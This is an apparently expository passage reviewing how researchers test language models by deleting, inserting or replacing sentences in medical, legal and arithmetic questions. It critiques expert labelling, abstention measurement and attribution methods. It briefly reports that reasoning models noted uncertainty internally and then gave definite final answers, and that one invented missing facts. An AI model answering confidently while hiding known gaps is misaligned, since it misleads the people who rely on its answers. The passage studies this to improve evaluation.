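Comparing different ways of shortening the questions avoids most of this problem. On three of the four sources, GPT-4o was about as accurate when the team deleted sentences according to its own labels (97, 79 and 83 per cent) as when they used the trainees' (96, 79 and 84). The trainees' labels were clearly better only on MedXpertQA, with 41 per cent against 25. (According to the paper's text, GPT-4o's labels sometimes reduced its accuracy, but the table shows gains on all four sources.) Low agreement alone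 is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, since about half of a model's labels can differ from the trainees' and the shortened questions can still contain enough information to answer.

The most useful result for a sentence-ablation test is the number of right answers that became wrong after the deletions, because it compares answers to the same question before and after. Hao and colleagues report this as the spurious rate, which ranges from 2.1 to 6.5 per cent for GPT-4o and from 8.8 to 18.5 per cent for Qwen-14B. Their formula divides by the number of questions a model first answered correctly, but the printed values fit division by the number of all retained questions. On MMLU, for example, they correspond to 3, 4, 5 and 19 questions out of 193.

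The losses are larger as a share of the originally right answers. On MedXpertQA, Qwen-14B lost 28 right answers and got 67 of the shortened questions right. At most 67 of its original right answers survived, so its hold rate was at most 67 out of 95 (67 plus the 28 lost), or 71 per cent. The same calculation gives GPT-4o a maximum of 91 per cent.

Hao and colleagues interpret a lost answer as a sign that the model had relied on spurious information. This holds only if the remaining sentences are enough to answer the question, and their own example casts doubt on that. A 29-year-old woman has had low back pain for five days, and the correct diagnosis is one of ten precisely worded positions of the sacrum, a bone at the base of the spine. The trainees marked only the opening sentence, which gives her age and complaint, as highly relevant. That sentence doesn't give enough information to choose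 between a "right-on-right" and a "left-on-left" sacral torsion, so it would be reasonable for a model to change its answer when the other three sentences were removed.

### Filtering by the clinicians' verdict

Researchers can test whether an edit matters to experts by having them answer both the original and edited versions of a case, instead of labelling sentences. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sense and Sensitivity* for medical triage, the task of deciding what level of care a patient needs. Ten physicians and five models made three yes-or-no decisions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the description more colourful or more hesitant. The edits did not remove sentences. Three physicians read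 each version given to the panel, and their majority answer on the original was treated as correct.

An edit meant to change only the tone could accidentally alter the medical content. To address this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the edit. They also recalculated the baseline for exactly those cases. The filter is an additional analysis and not a rule for entry into the benchmark, whose main results include the other cases. Accuracy on the filtered cases changed by the following number of percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of edit:

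| Decision | Physicians | MedGemma-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | +0.5 | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.2 | −6.9 | −0.7 |
| See a clinician | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.5 | −6.0 | −16.3 | −12.5 |
| Test or referral | +1.4 | +0.1 | −3.4 | −2.6 | −15.6 | −19.5 |
| Average | +0.8 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −3.6 | −13.0 | −14.2 |

(DeepSeek's three entries average −10.9, so the table contains an error. A first entry of −10.7 would fit the printed average.)

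The filter largely guarantees that doctors will look steadier than models. A case enters the analysis only if the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same, so their accuracy can change only through dissenting votes. The models' answers weren't filtered this way. Their columns are more informative because they show how often a model departs from the correct answer after an edit that didn't change the physicians' majority verdict. Even there, Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict doesn't prove that two versions are clinically equivalent. A doctor may become much less certain and still recommend a visit.

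The filter would be more valuable for sentence removal, because deleting a sentence normally changes the medical content. A panel of clinicians would answer each full question and each variant without seeing the official answer. The deleted sentence would count as decisive if the majority changed its answer or said the question no longer had one, and as not decisive if the majority gave the same answer to both. The triage analysis discards cases in which the verdict changed, but a sentence-ablation test needs them to calculate the hold rate on decisive sentences.

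The Waterloo group could have collected enough readings for this. Their 29 full questions and 152 variants make 181 texts, so three readings of each would total 543, fewer than the 1,476 judgements they collected. Finding enough readers would be harder. A clinician who has read the full question can't forget the missing sentence, so every version of a question needs new readers. With three readers per version, a question with five variants needs 18 clinicians, and the memory question, with 15 variants, needs 48.

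Gourabathina and colleagues seem to have had the same difficulty. They write that no physician saw more than one version of a case, but some cases had five versions with three readings each. Following that rule would take 15 physicians, and they had ten. Using different readers for each version also makes verdicts harder to compare, since a verdict may change because the readers changed. The filter would then discard a variant, or wrongly mark a sentence as decisive, for reasons unrelated to the text.

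### Lawyers' labels and computed answers

Lawyers have labelled the facts of court cases in more detail than the medical studies label symptoms. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) used 108 cases from the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland, in German, French and Italian. Three legal experts marked the passages that supported or opposed the court's decision in each case, and the rest counted as neutral. The team then removed one to four passages with the same label, leaving no trace in the text, and measured how this affected a model's confidence in its prediction.

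When experts label passages as supporting or opposing the decision, researchers can test a prediction that they cannot test with the Waterloo design. Deleting a supporting passage should lower the model's confidence, and deleting an opposing one should raise it. Santosh and colleagues inferred a label for each deletion from the sign of the change and compared it with the experts' label. They scored the match with F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the relevant items with few false alarms, and reaches 100 when every label is right.

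The models did poorly. For supporting passages, F1 was between 15 and 27 in German, 40 and 49 in French, and 11 and 20 in Italian. For opposing passages it never reached 4. The French scores are much higher mainly because supporting passages were much more common in the French test set. Choosing between "supports" and "opposes" by coin toss would score roughly 16 for supporting passages in German, 44 in French and 4 in Italian. The models therefore identified supporting passages somewhat better than chance in German and Italian, but hardly better in French.

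The scoring is also strict about neutral passages, because a deletion counts as neutral only if the confidence doesn't change at all. Santosh and colleagues recognise that their measure ignores the size of the change and call for one that includes it.

These results are dated because the models were classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and could only predict whether the court would approve or dismiss an appeal. One finding is still a useful warning that a model can give better answers without using the evidence better. Training a single model on all three languages and then adding machine-translated cases raised its prediction score in German from 68.7 to 70.6 but lowered its F1 for supporting passages from 27 to 22.

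A more recent legal benchmark, *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026), uses a program to calculate the right answers instead of asking lawyers about every case. Its 9,765 problems are about which possessions a bankrupt person can protect from creditors. Legal experts encoded the relevant statutes and more than 500 possessions for the program, which works out the best legal solution to each problem. The team can then add legally immaterial statements to a case without asking anyone whether the answer has changed. They tested 13 language models and report that performance fell sharply when such statements were present or when the reasoning became longer.

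The same program could in principle label deletions. In one of the benchmark's problems, a couple who file for bankruptcy in March 2024 had lived in Arizona since 2012 but moved to Wisconsin in 2021. Wisconsin law applies because they lived there for the 730 days before filing. Deleting the words about the move makes the facts point to Arizona law, while deleting the whole sentence about where they lived leaves no way to determine the state. A program that encodes the 730-day rule can detect both changes consistently across thousands of variants.

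To get this certainty, Servantez and colleagues excluded provisions that require a subjective judgement, such as whether a possession is "reasonably necessary", because a program can't settle them. Many disputes between lawyers are about that kind of wording.

Edits that should reverse an outcome also need checking. *PROSE* (2026), a study of models that predict guilty verdicts too readily, adds facts to Chinese criminal cases that should clear the defendant. Its review instructions include checking whether the new fact excuses every act that could support the charge. For example, an alibi for one of three thefts should not lead to an acquittal, so a model that still predicts guilt would be right.

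### Inserting a sentence that should not matter

Insertion tests can do without labels only if the added sentence is irrelevant. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tried to guarantee this in *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models*, the neurosurgery study mentioned earlier. They took a medical term from one of the wrong options and had GPT-4o write a sentence using it in a non-medical sense. If "cancer" was a wrong option, the added sentence might be "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer." They did this for 2,904 board exam questions and tested 28 models.

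Every model lost accuracy. General-purpose open models lost between 5.6 and 20.4 per cent, and proprietary models between 1.4 and 6.7 per cent. Models with lower scores on the original questions tended to lose more (rank correlation −0.66). Of the six models that passed the exam before the additions, one failed afterwards. The general-purpose open models lost the most accuracy on questions about neuropathology, the study of diseased nervous tissue.

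The figure of 20.4 per cent is the worst result among 28 models, and the irrelevant sentences were designed to be tempting. A sentence about the patient's favourite film would probably do less damage than one that repeats a wrong option. Vishwanath and colleagues write that filtering out such remarks is second nature to trained neurosurgeons, which is plausible, but they didn't test neurosurgeons or anyone else on the altered questions. They also don't describe an expert review of the sentences that GPT-4o wrote. Exam questions seldom mention a detail for no reason, so a person might also wonder why the zodiac sign was there.

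Santosh and colleagues made a similar change by replacing the name of the lower court in each Swiss case with that of another court. The outcome of an appeal shouldn't depend on which court heard the case first. The name averaged seven words in a text of about 350, yet replacing it changed up to 4.9 per cent of predictions from approval to dismissal and up to 4.8 per cent from dismissal to approval, depending on the model and language.

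### Where the experts disagree

Expert labels can settle whether a sentence matters in clear cases. A clinician would not change a diagnosis because of a patient's zodiac sign, and a statistician could not work out the missing mean in the white blood cell question. A large share of sentences fall between these extremes and are harder to label.

Clinicians reviewed the initial labels for the 3,450 sentences in Soni and Demner-Fushman's hospital notes and agreed with 77 per cent of them. One of the authors then reviewed the clinicians' labels and agreed with 85 per cent. Both figures are probably higher than independent labelling would produce, because the reviewers could see the existing label and only had to accept it. The most common correction in both rounds was from "essential" to "supplementary", which accounted for 40 per cent of the changes in the first round and 56 per cent in the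 second. The reviewers therefore disagreed most often about whether a helpful sentence was also necessary, which is the distinction that determines whether a sentence is decisive.

Lanz and Pecina (2025), in *CUNI-a at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, built a system to find the essential sentences in these notes and described the category as loosely defined and open to interpretation. Their best combination of small models achieved an F1 of 58.6 on the 20 development cases, compared with 48.8 for calling every sentence essential. Automatic labelling of this kind would not be a good substitute for a panel. In a later edition of the task, described in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), systems must find the minimal set of supporting sentences. This target is more precise but not always unique, because two sentences that report the same fact can each belong to a different minimal set.

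Lawyers can disagree even more. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two experts in human rights law to predict the outcome of 40 cases before the European Court of Human Rights and highlight the facts behind each prediction. Some cases involved several articles of the human rights convention, which made 76 case-article pairs. The average agreement between their highlights, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No case-article pair scored above 0.56.

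Xu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to missing context. The experts had not been told which allegation was the main one, or which part of a long article the applicant was relying on. Some of the disagreement arises because the convention is deliberately abstract and more than one line of argument can justify the same outcome, so two lawyers may rely on different facts without either being wrong.

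The Swiss experts agreed much more closely, although the two studies used different measures. They had read the court's reasoning before they labelled the facts, whereas the human rights experts had to reach their own conclusion. Experts who know the verdict label more consistently, but their labels then show which facts the court used rather than which facts a lawyer would need to predict the decision. Similarly, in a medical test, clinicians who saw the official diagnosis first might mark the glove-shaped rash as a vital clue that they would otherwise have overlooked.

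Disagreement on this scale can distort the results even for a perfect model. For example, if 100 of 400 deletions remove a decisive sentence and experts mislabel 15 per cent of each group, they will call 130 sentences decisive, 45 of them wrongly. A perfect model keeps its answer on those 45, so its hold rate on sentences labelled decisive will be 35 per cent instead of 0. On the other sentences, its hold rate will be 94 per cent instead of 100. Because decisive sentences are in the minority, labelling errors distort the hold rate used to detect unsupported answers much more than the one used to detect fragile answers.

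To reduce the distortion, a tester can calculate the hold rate on decisive sentences using only those that every expert independently labelled decisive. Hao and colleagues couldn't have done this consistently, because some of their questions had labels from only one trainee. In their closing survey, 59 per cent of the trainees who responded said the labelling task was moderately ambiguous. The team describes the labels as consensus-based approximations, not definitive ground truth.

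## Tests that remove information the answer needs

A sentence-ablation test removes a decisive sentence only when a question happens to contain one, so some researchers delete necessary information on purpose. In their tests, an unchanged, confident answer may be a fault, and the best reply is often to abstain. Most of the medical versions still score only accuracy, so a reply that information is missing scores the same as a wrong guess.

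### Removing one kind of patient information

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, divided the content of medical exam questions into six categories and used GPT-4o to remove one category at a time. They took the questions from Medbullets and from MedQA, a collection based on the United States licensing exam. They excluded the 227 MedQA questions that test basic science and kept the other 1,046. They tested five commercial models (GPT-4o and two versions each of Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5) and three small open models built on Llama 3.

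Accuracy fell on average whichever category was missing, but the order of importance depended on the collection:

| Category removed | Examples | Loss of accuracy on MedQA | Rank on Medbullets (1 = largest loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | Findings on examination | Among the two largest | 3 |
| Test results | Blood tests, imaging | Among the two largest | 4 |
| History | Main complaint, when it began | Intermediate | 1 |
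| Past history | Earlier illnesses, family history, drug use | Intermediate | 5 |
| Demographic data | Age, sex, race, occupation | Among the two smallest | 2 |
| Other | Who came with the patient | Among the two smallest | 6 |

Lim and colleagues advise users to include test results and examination findings in every query, and to add personal details when a case is complex. The advice is reasonable on average, but a category's average effect does not reliably predict its effect on a single question. The mortuary sentence matters in the rash question, yet it counts as demographic data, which hardly mattered on MedQA as a whole.

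The last category works as a rough control. GPT-4o rewrote the question in all six conditions, so removing the name of the person who came with the patient shows roughly how much rewriting alone lowers accuracy. The drop seems to have been small. On the Medbullets questions about treatment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more accurate without the "other" information, and Gemini did better without the demographic data.

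Commercial models were more accurate than open ones but lost more accuracy when test results or examination findings were missing. The larger drop does not make them less reliable. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on a test with four options, so a model that starts at 90 per cent can lose 65 points before it reaches that level, while one that starts at 55 per cent can lose only 30. A large drop may also mean that the model had been using the findings, as a doctor would want.

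The experiment cannot show whether the models were overconfident. Lim and colleagues told each model to give its decision first and then explain it, and they scored only the decision. A model could mention the missing blood test only in its explanation, so it got no credit for doing so.

### Cutting an abstract in half

In one experiment, cutting the text in half did more harm than removing it altogether. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* tested MedGemma, Google's medical language model, on 1,000 research questions from PubMedQA. Each question comes with the abstract of a scientific paper, and the model must answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Random guessing would score 33.3 per cent.

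| Text supplied with the question | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 31.0 |
| First quarter of the abstract | 13.7 | 18.6 |
| First half | 13.8 | 23.4 |
| Last half | 44.5 | not tested |
| Background sentences only | 28.9 | 19.8 |
| Results sentences only | 41.9 | 40.0 |
| Whole abstract | 45.8 | 38.2 |

The paper contradicts itself about which half of the abstract matters more. Its discussion attributes the collapse to losing the beginning and recommends shortening texts from the end. Its methods section and results table describe the reverse, with a score of 13.8 per cent with only the first half and 44.5 per cent with only the last half. The table's other rows support this, because abstracts usually give their findings near the end, and the results sentences alone produced almost as high a score as the whole abstract. Following the paper's recommendation would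 probably remove the part that contains the answer.

The paper concludes that partial context misleads the model, but caution could also explain a score so far below random guessing. A model that reads a study's aims and methods but finds no results might reply "maybe", which is the closest the format allows to abstaining. A careful reader might do the same, but the scoring would count this as an error whenever the official answer was "yes" or "no". The paper does not report how often the model chose each answer under each condition, so the 13.8 per cent could reflect confident mistakes, sensible caution, or both.

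The way the text was cut may also have contributed. The first-half condition counts words, so it can stop mid-sentence. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.3 per cent when another condition cut the abstract to about half at a sentence boundary. If that condition also kept the beginning, as seems likely, most of the collapse came from a broken sentence or a few missing words rather than from the loss of the results.

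### Problems with one fact missing

Doctors can disagree about whether a diagnosis needs a particular finding, but a mathematician can prove that a calculation needs a particular number. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, built a test on this difference. In one of their examples, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then

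y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The problem doesn't give x₀, so nobody can calculate y. Li and colleagues call a problem underspecified if its rules and known values don't determine the target. They used problems that become solvable once the model learns one more value. A sentence stating that value would be provably decisive, so no panel of experts would have to judge whether it was.

*QuestBench* contains school arithmetic, written either in words or as equations, along with logic and planning problems. The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person called Alice and ask whether she has a certain property. The planning problems ask for the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks when the model knows only part of the starting arrangement. For each problem, the model receives a list of possible questions and has to select one whose answer would make the problem solvable. These are the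 percentages of correct selections when the models received no worked examples:

| Model | Arithmetic in words | Arithmetic in equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91 | 98 | 50 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85 | 97 | 37 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 | 95 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 97 | 27 | 24 |
| Simple search program, ten steps deep | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 94 |

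The arithmetic problems are much smaller, averaging three or four possible questions, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning. The models could therefore find an obvious gap but often failed when they had to trace a long chain of rules to reach it. A medical history is closer to the problems with long chains, since a finding may matter only because it rules out one of many diagnoses.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models fail to find the gap because they can't solve the problem. They restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that the model then solved in at least one completed version. GPT-4o passed this filter on all 1,150 logic problems but had selected the right question for only 27 per cent of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the answer to a logic problem is either true or false, and a model with several completed versions to try could easily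 get one right by luck. The filter is stricter for the planning problems, where GPT-4o's score rose from 24 to 33 per cent and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 47 to 54 per cent. Gemini therefore still missed about half of the right questions on planning problems it could solve.

These scores are not abstention rates, because a list of possible questions is a hint that something may be missing, and a patient's message contains no such hint. The planning experiments come closer to measuring abstention because the models could also reply "not sure", though they tended not to.

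### How often models decline to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures what models do when nobody tells them to look for missing information. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but does not say what the dog weighs. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some ask about things that nobody knows or start from a false assumption. The ones relevant here lack necessary context.

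To create some of the benchmark's incomplete questions, the team took mathematics and science questions and deleted everything before the final question. For MediQ, a set of medical questions, they removed all information about the patient. They also kept the complete versions so that a model could not do well by refusing every question.

They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification, or answered part of the question while naming what was missing. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were appropriate. Suppose a test has 100 variants that lack a decisive sentence and 300 that do not. A model that abstains on 60 of the first group and 30 of the second has a recall of 60 per cent and a precision of 67 per cent (60 out of 90).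 A model that always abstains has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 25 per cent.

Abstention recall on MediQ was close to zero, meaning that the models nearly always answered medical questions about patients they knew nothing about. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions about unknowable things, so the models could abstain in other situations. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged which replies were abstentions, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain the result. It found 83 per cent of the abstentions in a human-labelled sample. Its instructions also included the correct label for each question, which would more likely raise recall than lower it.

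Larger models were not noticeably better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. Training models to reason step by step made them worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where they were more accurate on complete questions. One of them, s1, invented the information missing from an arithmetic problem. Letting s1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

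Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for definite correct answers encourages them to give definite answers to every question. They found some support for this in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Recall dropped after the stage that rewarded verifiable answers. But on questions with missing context, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model was learning to imitate example replies, so rewards for correct answers are probably not the whole cause. The team suggests that the examples included few such questions.

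A model may also detect the gap and answer anyway. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate text and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. A tester who reads only the final answer would miss this, so it helps to keep the reasoning, where the developer makes it available, and to ask the model afterwards in a separate session whether the variant lacks anything important.

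The effect of instructions is also evidence that models fail to abstain at least partly because they answer by default. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a general instruction describing when a model should not answer, models abstained more often without a significant loss of precision. They doubt that this fixes an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But a model that could not tell complete questions from incomplete ones would have started abstaining on both, and its precision would have fallen.

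All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current systems. The method is easy to repeat on a newer model, and a tester should do so before assuming that the problem has persisted or gone away.

### Why an answer might survive

A held answer is ambiguous even when the deleted sentence looks decisive. At least four causes are possible, and each of them predicts something different if the tester changes the question again:

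| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining text supports the answer | Clinicians answer the variant without seeing the official answer | They give the same answer |
| The model names the most common answer for cases of this type | Ask with only a bare outline of the complaint | The same answer comes back |
| The model has memorised the question | Write a new question with the same clues and delete the same one | The answer holds on the published question but not on the new one |
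| The answer options give it away | Show the options without the case, then ask the variant without options | The right option comes back without the case, but the answer is lost without the options |

The first cause means that the sentence was not decisive after all, so the fault lies with the label and not with the model.

Cues in the answer options are the easiest to measure. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) showed three models only the four answer options, without the case or question. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers also replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options", which then became the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 1,259 MedQA questions.

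| Model | Case and options | Case without options | Options only | Options only, correct one replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4 | 90.1 | 44.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.4 | 88.5 | 38.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8 | 89.6 | 39.0 | 14.5 |

Some of GPT-5-mini's 44.1 per cent must come from lucky guesses. If the model could identify the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed at random among the four options on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.441, so k is about 25 per cent. The same calculation gives 18 or 19 per cent for the other two models. On two other collections, the three models scored between 37 and 52 per cent when given only the options.

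The options-only score gives a deletion test a baseline. GPT-5-mini answered 94.4 per cent of the complete questions correctly, and only those would enter a sentence-ablation test. It answered 44.1 per cent correctly from the options alone. If it had also answered all of those correctly in their complete form, it would hold on 44.1/94.4, or 47 per cent, of the tested questions after losing the whole case. If as many as possible were among the 5.6 per cent it had got wrong, it would hold on 38.5/94.4, or 41 per cent. A multiple-choice hold rate of 45 per cent on decisive sentences could therefore come from the options alone.

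Options-only prompts do not separate option cues from memory, however, and in this experiment the instructions made the two especially hard to distinguish. Cocchieri and colleagues told the models that they had been trained on the collection and should recall the answer, or guess if they could not. Their examples show that a model can arrive at the right option in very different ways:

- For a question about a newborn's inward-turning foot, the options were a brace, two operations and reassurance. GPT-5-mini inferred from these that the question probably concerned either clubfoot or a milder deformity, and correctly chose reassurance.
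- For a question about how quickly alginate, a material for taking dental impressions, forms a gel, the options were four ranges of minutes. The model's reasoning wandered to inhaled medicines and then to a muscle relaxant that lasts three to four minutes. That happened to be the right range.

Both answers count as correct, although the model used medical knowledge to reconstruct the subject in the first example and seems to have answered the second without identifying the question.

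Cocchieri and colleagues interpret the collapse in the last column as evidence that the models were using fragile shortcuts instead of medical reasoning. But a sensible person who could not see the question would also have little reason to reject all three real options. The collapse is better evidence about what the models had memorized. A model that had memorized an item in full would detect that the correct option was missing, and scores of 3.5 and 0.8 per cent suggest that GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash rarely did. They could still have memorized a loose association between certain words and a correct answer.

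The Waterloo studies removed the options, so option cues cannot explain their hold rates, but memorisation could, because the questions come from a published sample test. To check for memorisation, a tester could write new questions or ask the model to supply the deleted sentence. If the model reproduces an arbitrary detail, such as the patient's exact age or an unusual hobby, it has probably seen the question. A typical detail is weaker evidence because the model could supply it from general knowledge. For example, the mean of 7,500 missing from the white blood cell question is an ordinary count.

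A tester can use pairs of cases to distinguish memory from a guess based on how common each diagnosis is. The tester takes a published question about a rare disease and writes a second version that differs in one sentence and describes a common disease. Deleting that sentence from both versions makes them identical, so a model that gives a single answer can be right about only one of them. A model relying on base rates will name the common disease. If it names the rare one, memory is the more likely explanation, provided that clinicians who read the shortened text would not name it too. With equal numbers of rare and common cases, a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can have a hold rate of at most 50 per cent on these deletions.

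Several causes can combine to produce one answer. A model might partly remember a question, use the options to narrow the choice, and then select the most common diagnosis. The checks are therefore better at showing how much each cause can contribute than at assigning every answer to a single cause.

### When a clinician would answer too

A model is sometimes right to keep its answer when information is missing, as good clinicians also work from partial information. In one *ReMedQA* question, a 56-year-old man arrives unconscious after a car accident, with very low blood pressure and no breath sounds on the left side of his chest. The doctors suspect a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the lungs and heart, and prepare to release it with a needle. The description mentions no chest X-ray, but they are right to go ahead because the signs point strongly to one cause and the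 patient could die while they waited for one. A model that still recommended the needle after the sentence about his broken leg was removed would be doing the same.

The defence fails in the dog example because the dose depends on the dog's weight, which a vet cannot know from experience. At 5 milligrams per kilogram, a 10-kilogram dog needs 50 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog needs 150. A good vet could still help by explaining how to calculate the dose and asking for the weight, which the owner can easily find out. *AbstentionBench* would count this reply as abstention, although it contains most of the answer.

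Most medical cases lie between these two. Suppose 100 patients fit a shortened description, and 80 of them have the same common disease. A clinician who says this disease is likely is using the evidence well, but one who states it as a fact will be wrong about 20 people. A sentence-ablation test would not reveal the difference, because it scores the reply against the one patient in the exam question, and both replies count as correct if that patient is among the 80.

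Answering from partial information is therefore right when the remaining evidence clearly favours one answer, when the same action would be best for every diagnosis still possible, or when delay is more dangerous than a mistake. The reply should be no more certain than the evidence allows. A good clinician will ask a quick question first if the answer could change the decision and there is time to ask.

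The comparison must also allow the model to behave like a clinician. The single-word answer required of MedGemma, the options in Lim and colleagues' questions and Waterloo's one-sentence limit all push a model towards a verdict. A doctor taking an exam under the same rules would also make a best guess, and would not be considered reckless for it. Comparing the model with the clinicians who label the variants would be fairer if both could ask for more information and state their confidence.

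## What removing one sentence at a time cannot detect

Deleting one sentence tests whether a model's performance depends on it when all the others are present. A patient may leave out two or three details at once, and a tester often can't predict the combined effect from the effect of deleting each sentence alone.

The basic measurement is the leave-one-out score. For sentence i,

leave-one-out score = result on the full text − result without sentence i

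In a graded test, the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In the Waterloo deletion tests, the model answers every question correctly before any sentence is removed, so a sentence scores 0 if its variant holds and 1 if it doesn't. The hold rate is 1 minus the average score. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can use a finer scale. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the logarithm of the probability the model gives its original reply. A sentence whose removal halves that probability scores 0.69, however likely the reply was to begin with.

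### Redundant sentences

The rash question gives the location of the rash in its opening sentence (A) and again in the examination sentence (B). Only the mortuary sentence (C) suggests latex gloves. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only removable sentences, and that the examination adds nothing except the location. A sensible model then answers "latex gloves" only when the text includes C and at least one of A and B. A careless model gives this answer whenever the text includes C, wherever the rash is.

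| Sentences left | Sensible model correct? | Careless model correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| C only | 0 | 1 |
| A only, B only, or none | 0 | 0 |

Single deletions produce only the second, third and fourth rows. Both models have leave-one-out scores of 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, and a hold rate of two in three. They differ only when A and B are both missing. The sensible model then drops its answer, while the careless one still answers that gloves caused the rash, even though the rash could be anywhere on the body.

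Labelling the decisive sentences does not solve this problem. An expert could do without either A or B alone, so neither is decisive, and both models score perfectly because they keep their answer when A or B is deleted and change it when C is deleted. Asking experts which sentences convey the same fact, then deleting each group together, would help more. In this example, that takes one extra query.

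A score of zero can also mean that the model already knew the fact from its training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to identify such cases with a rule based on *AttriBoT*'s scores. The rule turns the positive scores into shares of their total. If a text has k parts, any part with a share below 1/k counts as mainly covered by the model's existing knowledge. The rule would classify both A and B this way for the sensible model, even though that model needs at least one of them to answer.

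### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, gives redundant sentences some credit. Start with only the question sentence, add the other sentences in a random order, and credit each one with any change in the result when it arrives. A sentence's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For the sensible model there are six:

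| Order of arrival | Sentence that makes the answer correct |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A and B get 1/6 each. For the careless model, A and B have values of 0 and C has a value of 1, so Shapley values distinguish the two models where leave-one-out scores can't. A leave-one-out score depends only on the orders in which the sentence comes last, and in those orders A adds nothing because B has already supplied the location.

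Shapley values always add up to the difference between the result on the full text and the result on the bare question, but leave-one-out scores may not. Calculating a dog's prednisone dose requires both the dose per kilogram and the dog's weight, so each fact has a leave-one-out score of 1 and the total is 2. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, for a total of 1.

A necessary fact can still get a low Shapley value if several sentences state it. If one sentence gave the location of the rash, it and the mortuary sentence would each get 1/2 of the credit. If five sentences gave it, each would get 1/30, or 1/6 in total, and the mortuary sentence would get 5/6, although the location is just as necessary as before. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) measures how much an attribution method spreads credit over repeated text, and treats less spreading as better.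 But concentrating the credit on one copy could also mislead a tester, since deleting only that copy would change nothing.

The main obstacle to testing combinations of deletions is the number of versions to run and grade. A question with ten removable sentences has 10 single deletions and 45 pairs. An exact Shapley calculation needs results for all 1,024 subsets, including the full text and the bare question. If six people grade each reply, as in the 2025 Waterloo study, the single deletions require 60 judgements, the pairs 270, and the Shapley calculation 6,144. The memory question, which has 15 removable sentences, has 105 pairs and 32,768 subsets.

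### Learning from random deletions

A tester can estimate the effects of many combinations from a random sample of them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed the tool that Hao and colleagues later used on medical exam questions. It works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it.
2. Calculate how probable the model's original reply would be after this shortened text. The model doesn't write a new reply, so there is nothing to grade.
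3. Convert the probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to predict with a simple formula.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, then fit a formula that predicts the result by adding up a weight for each sentence present. The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes the weights of unimportant sentences to zero.

The weights are the attribution scores. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. Fewer deletions are enough because a reply usually depends on only a few sentences. The number required grows in proportion to the number of sentences the reply depends on, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

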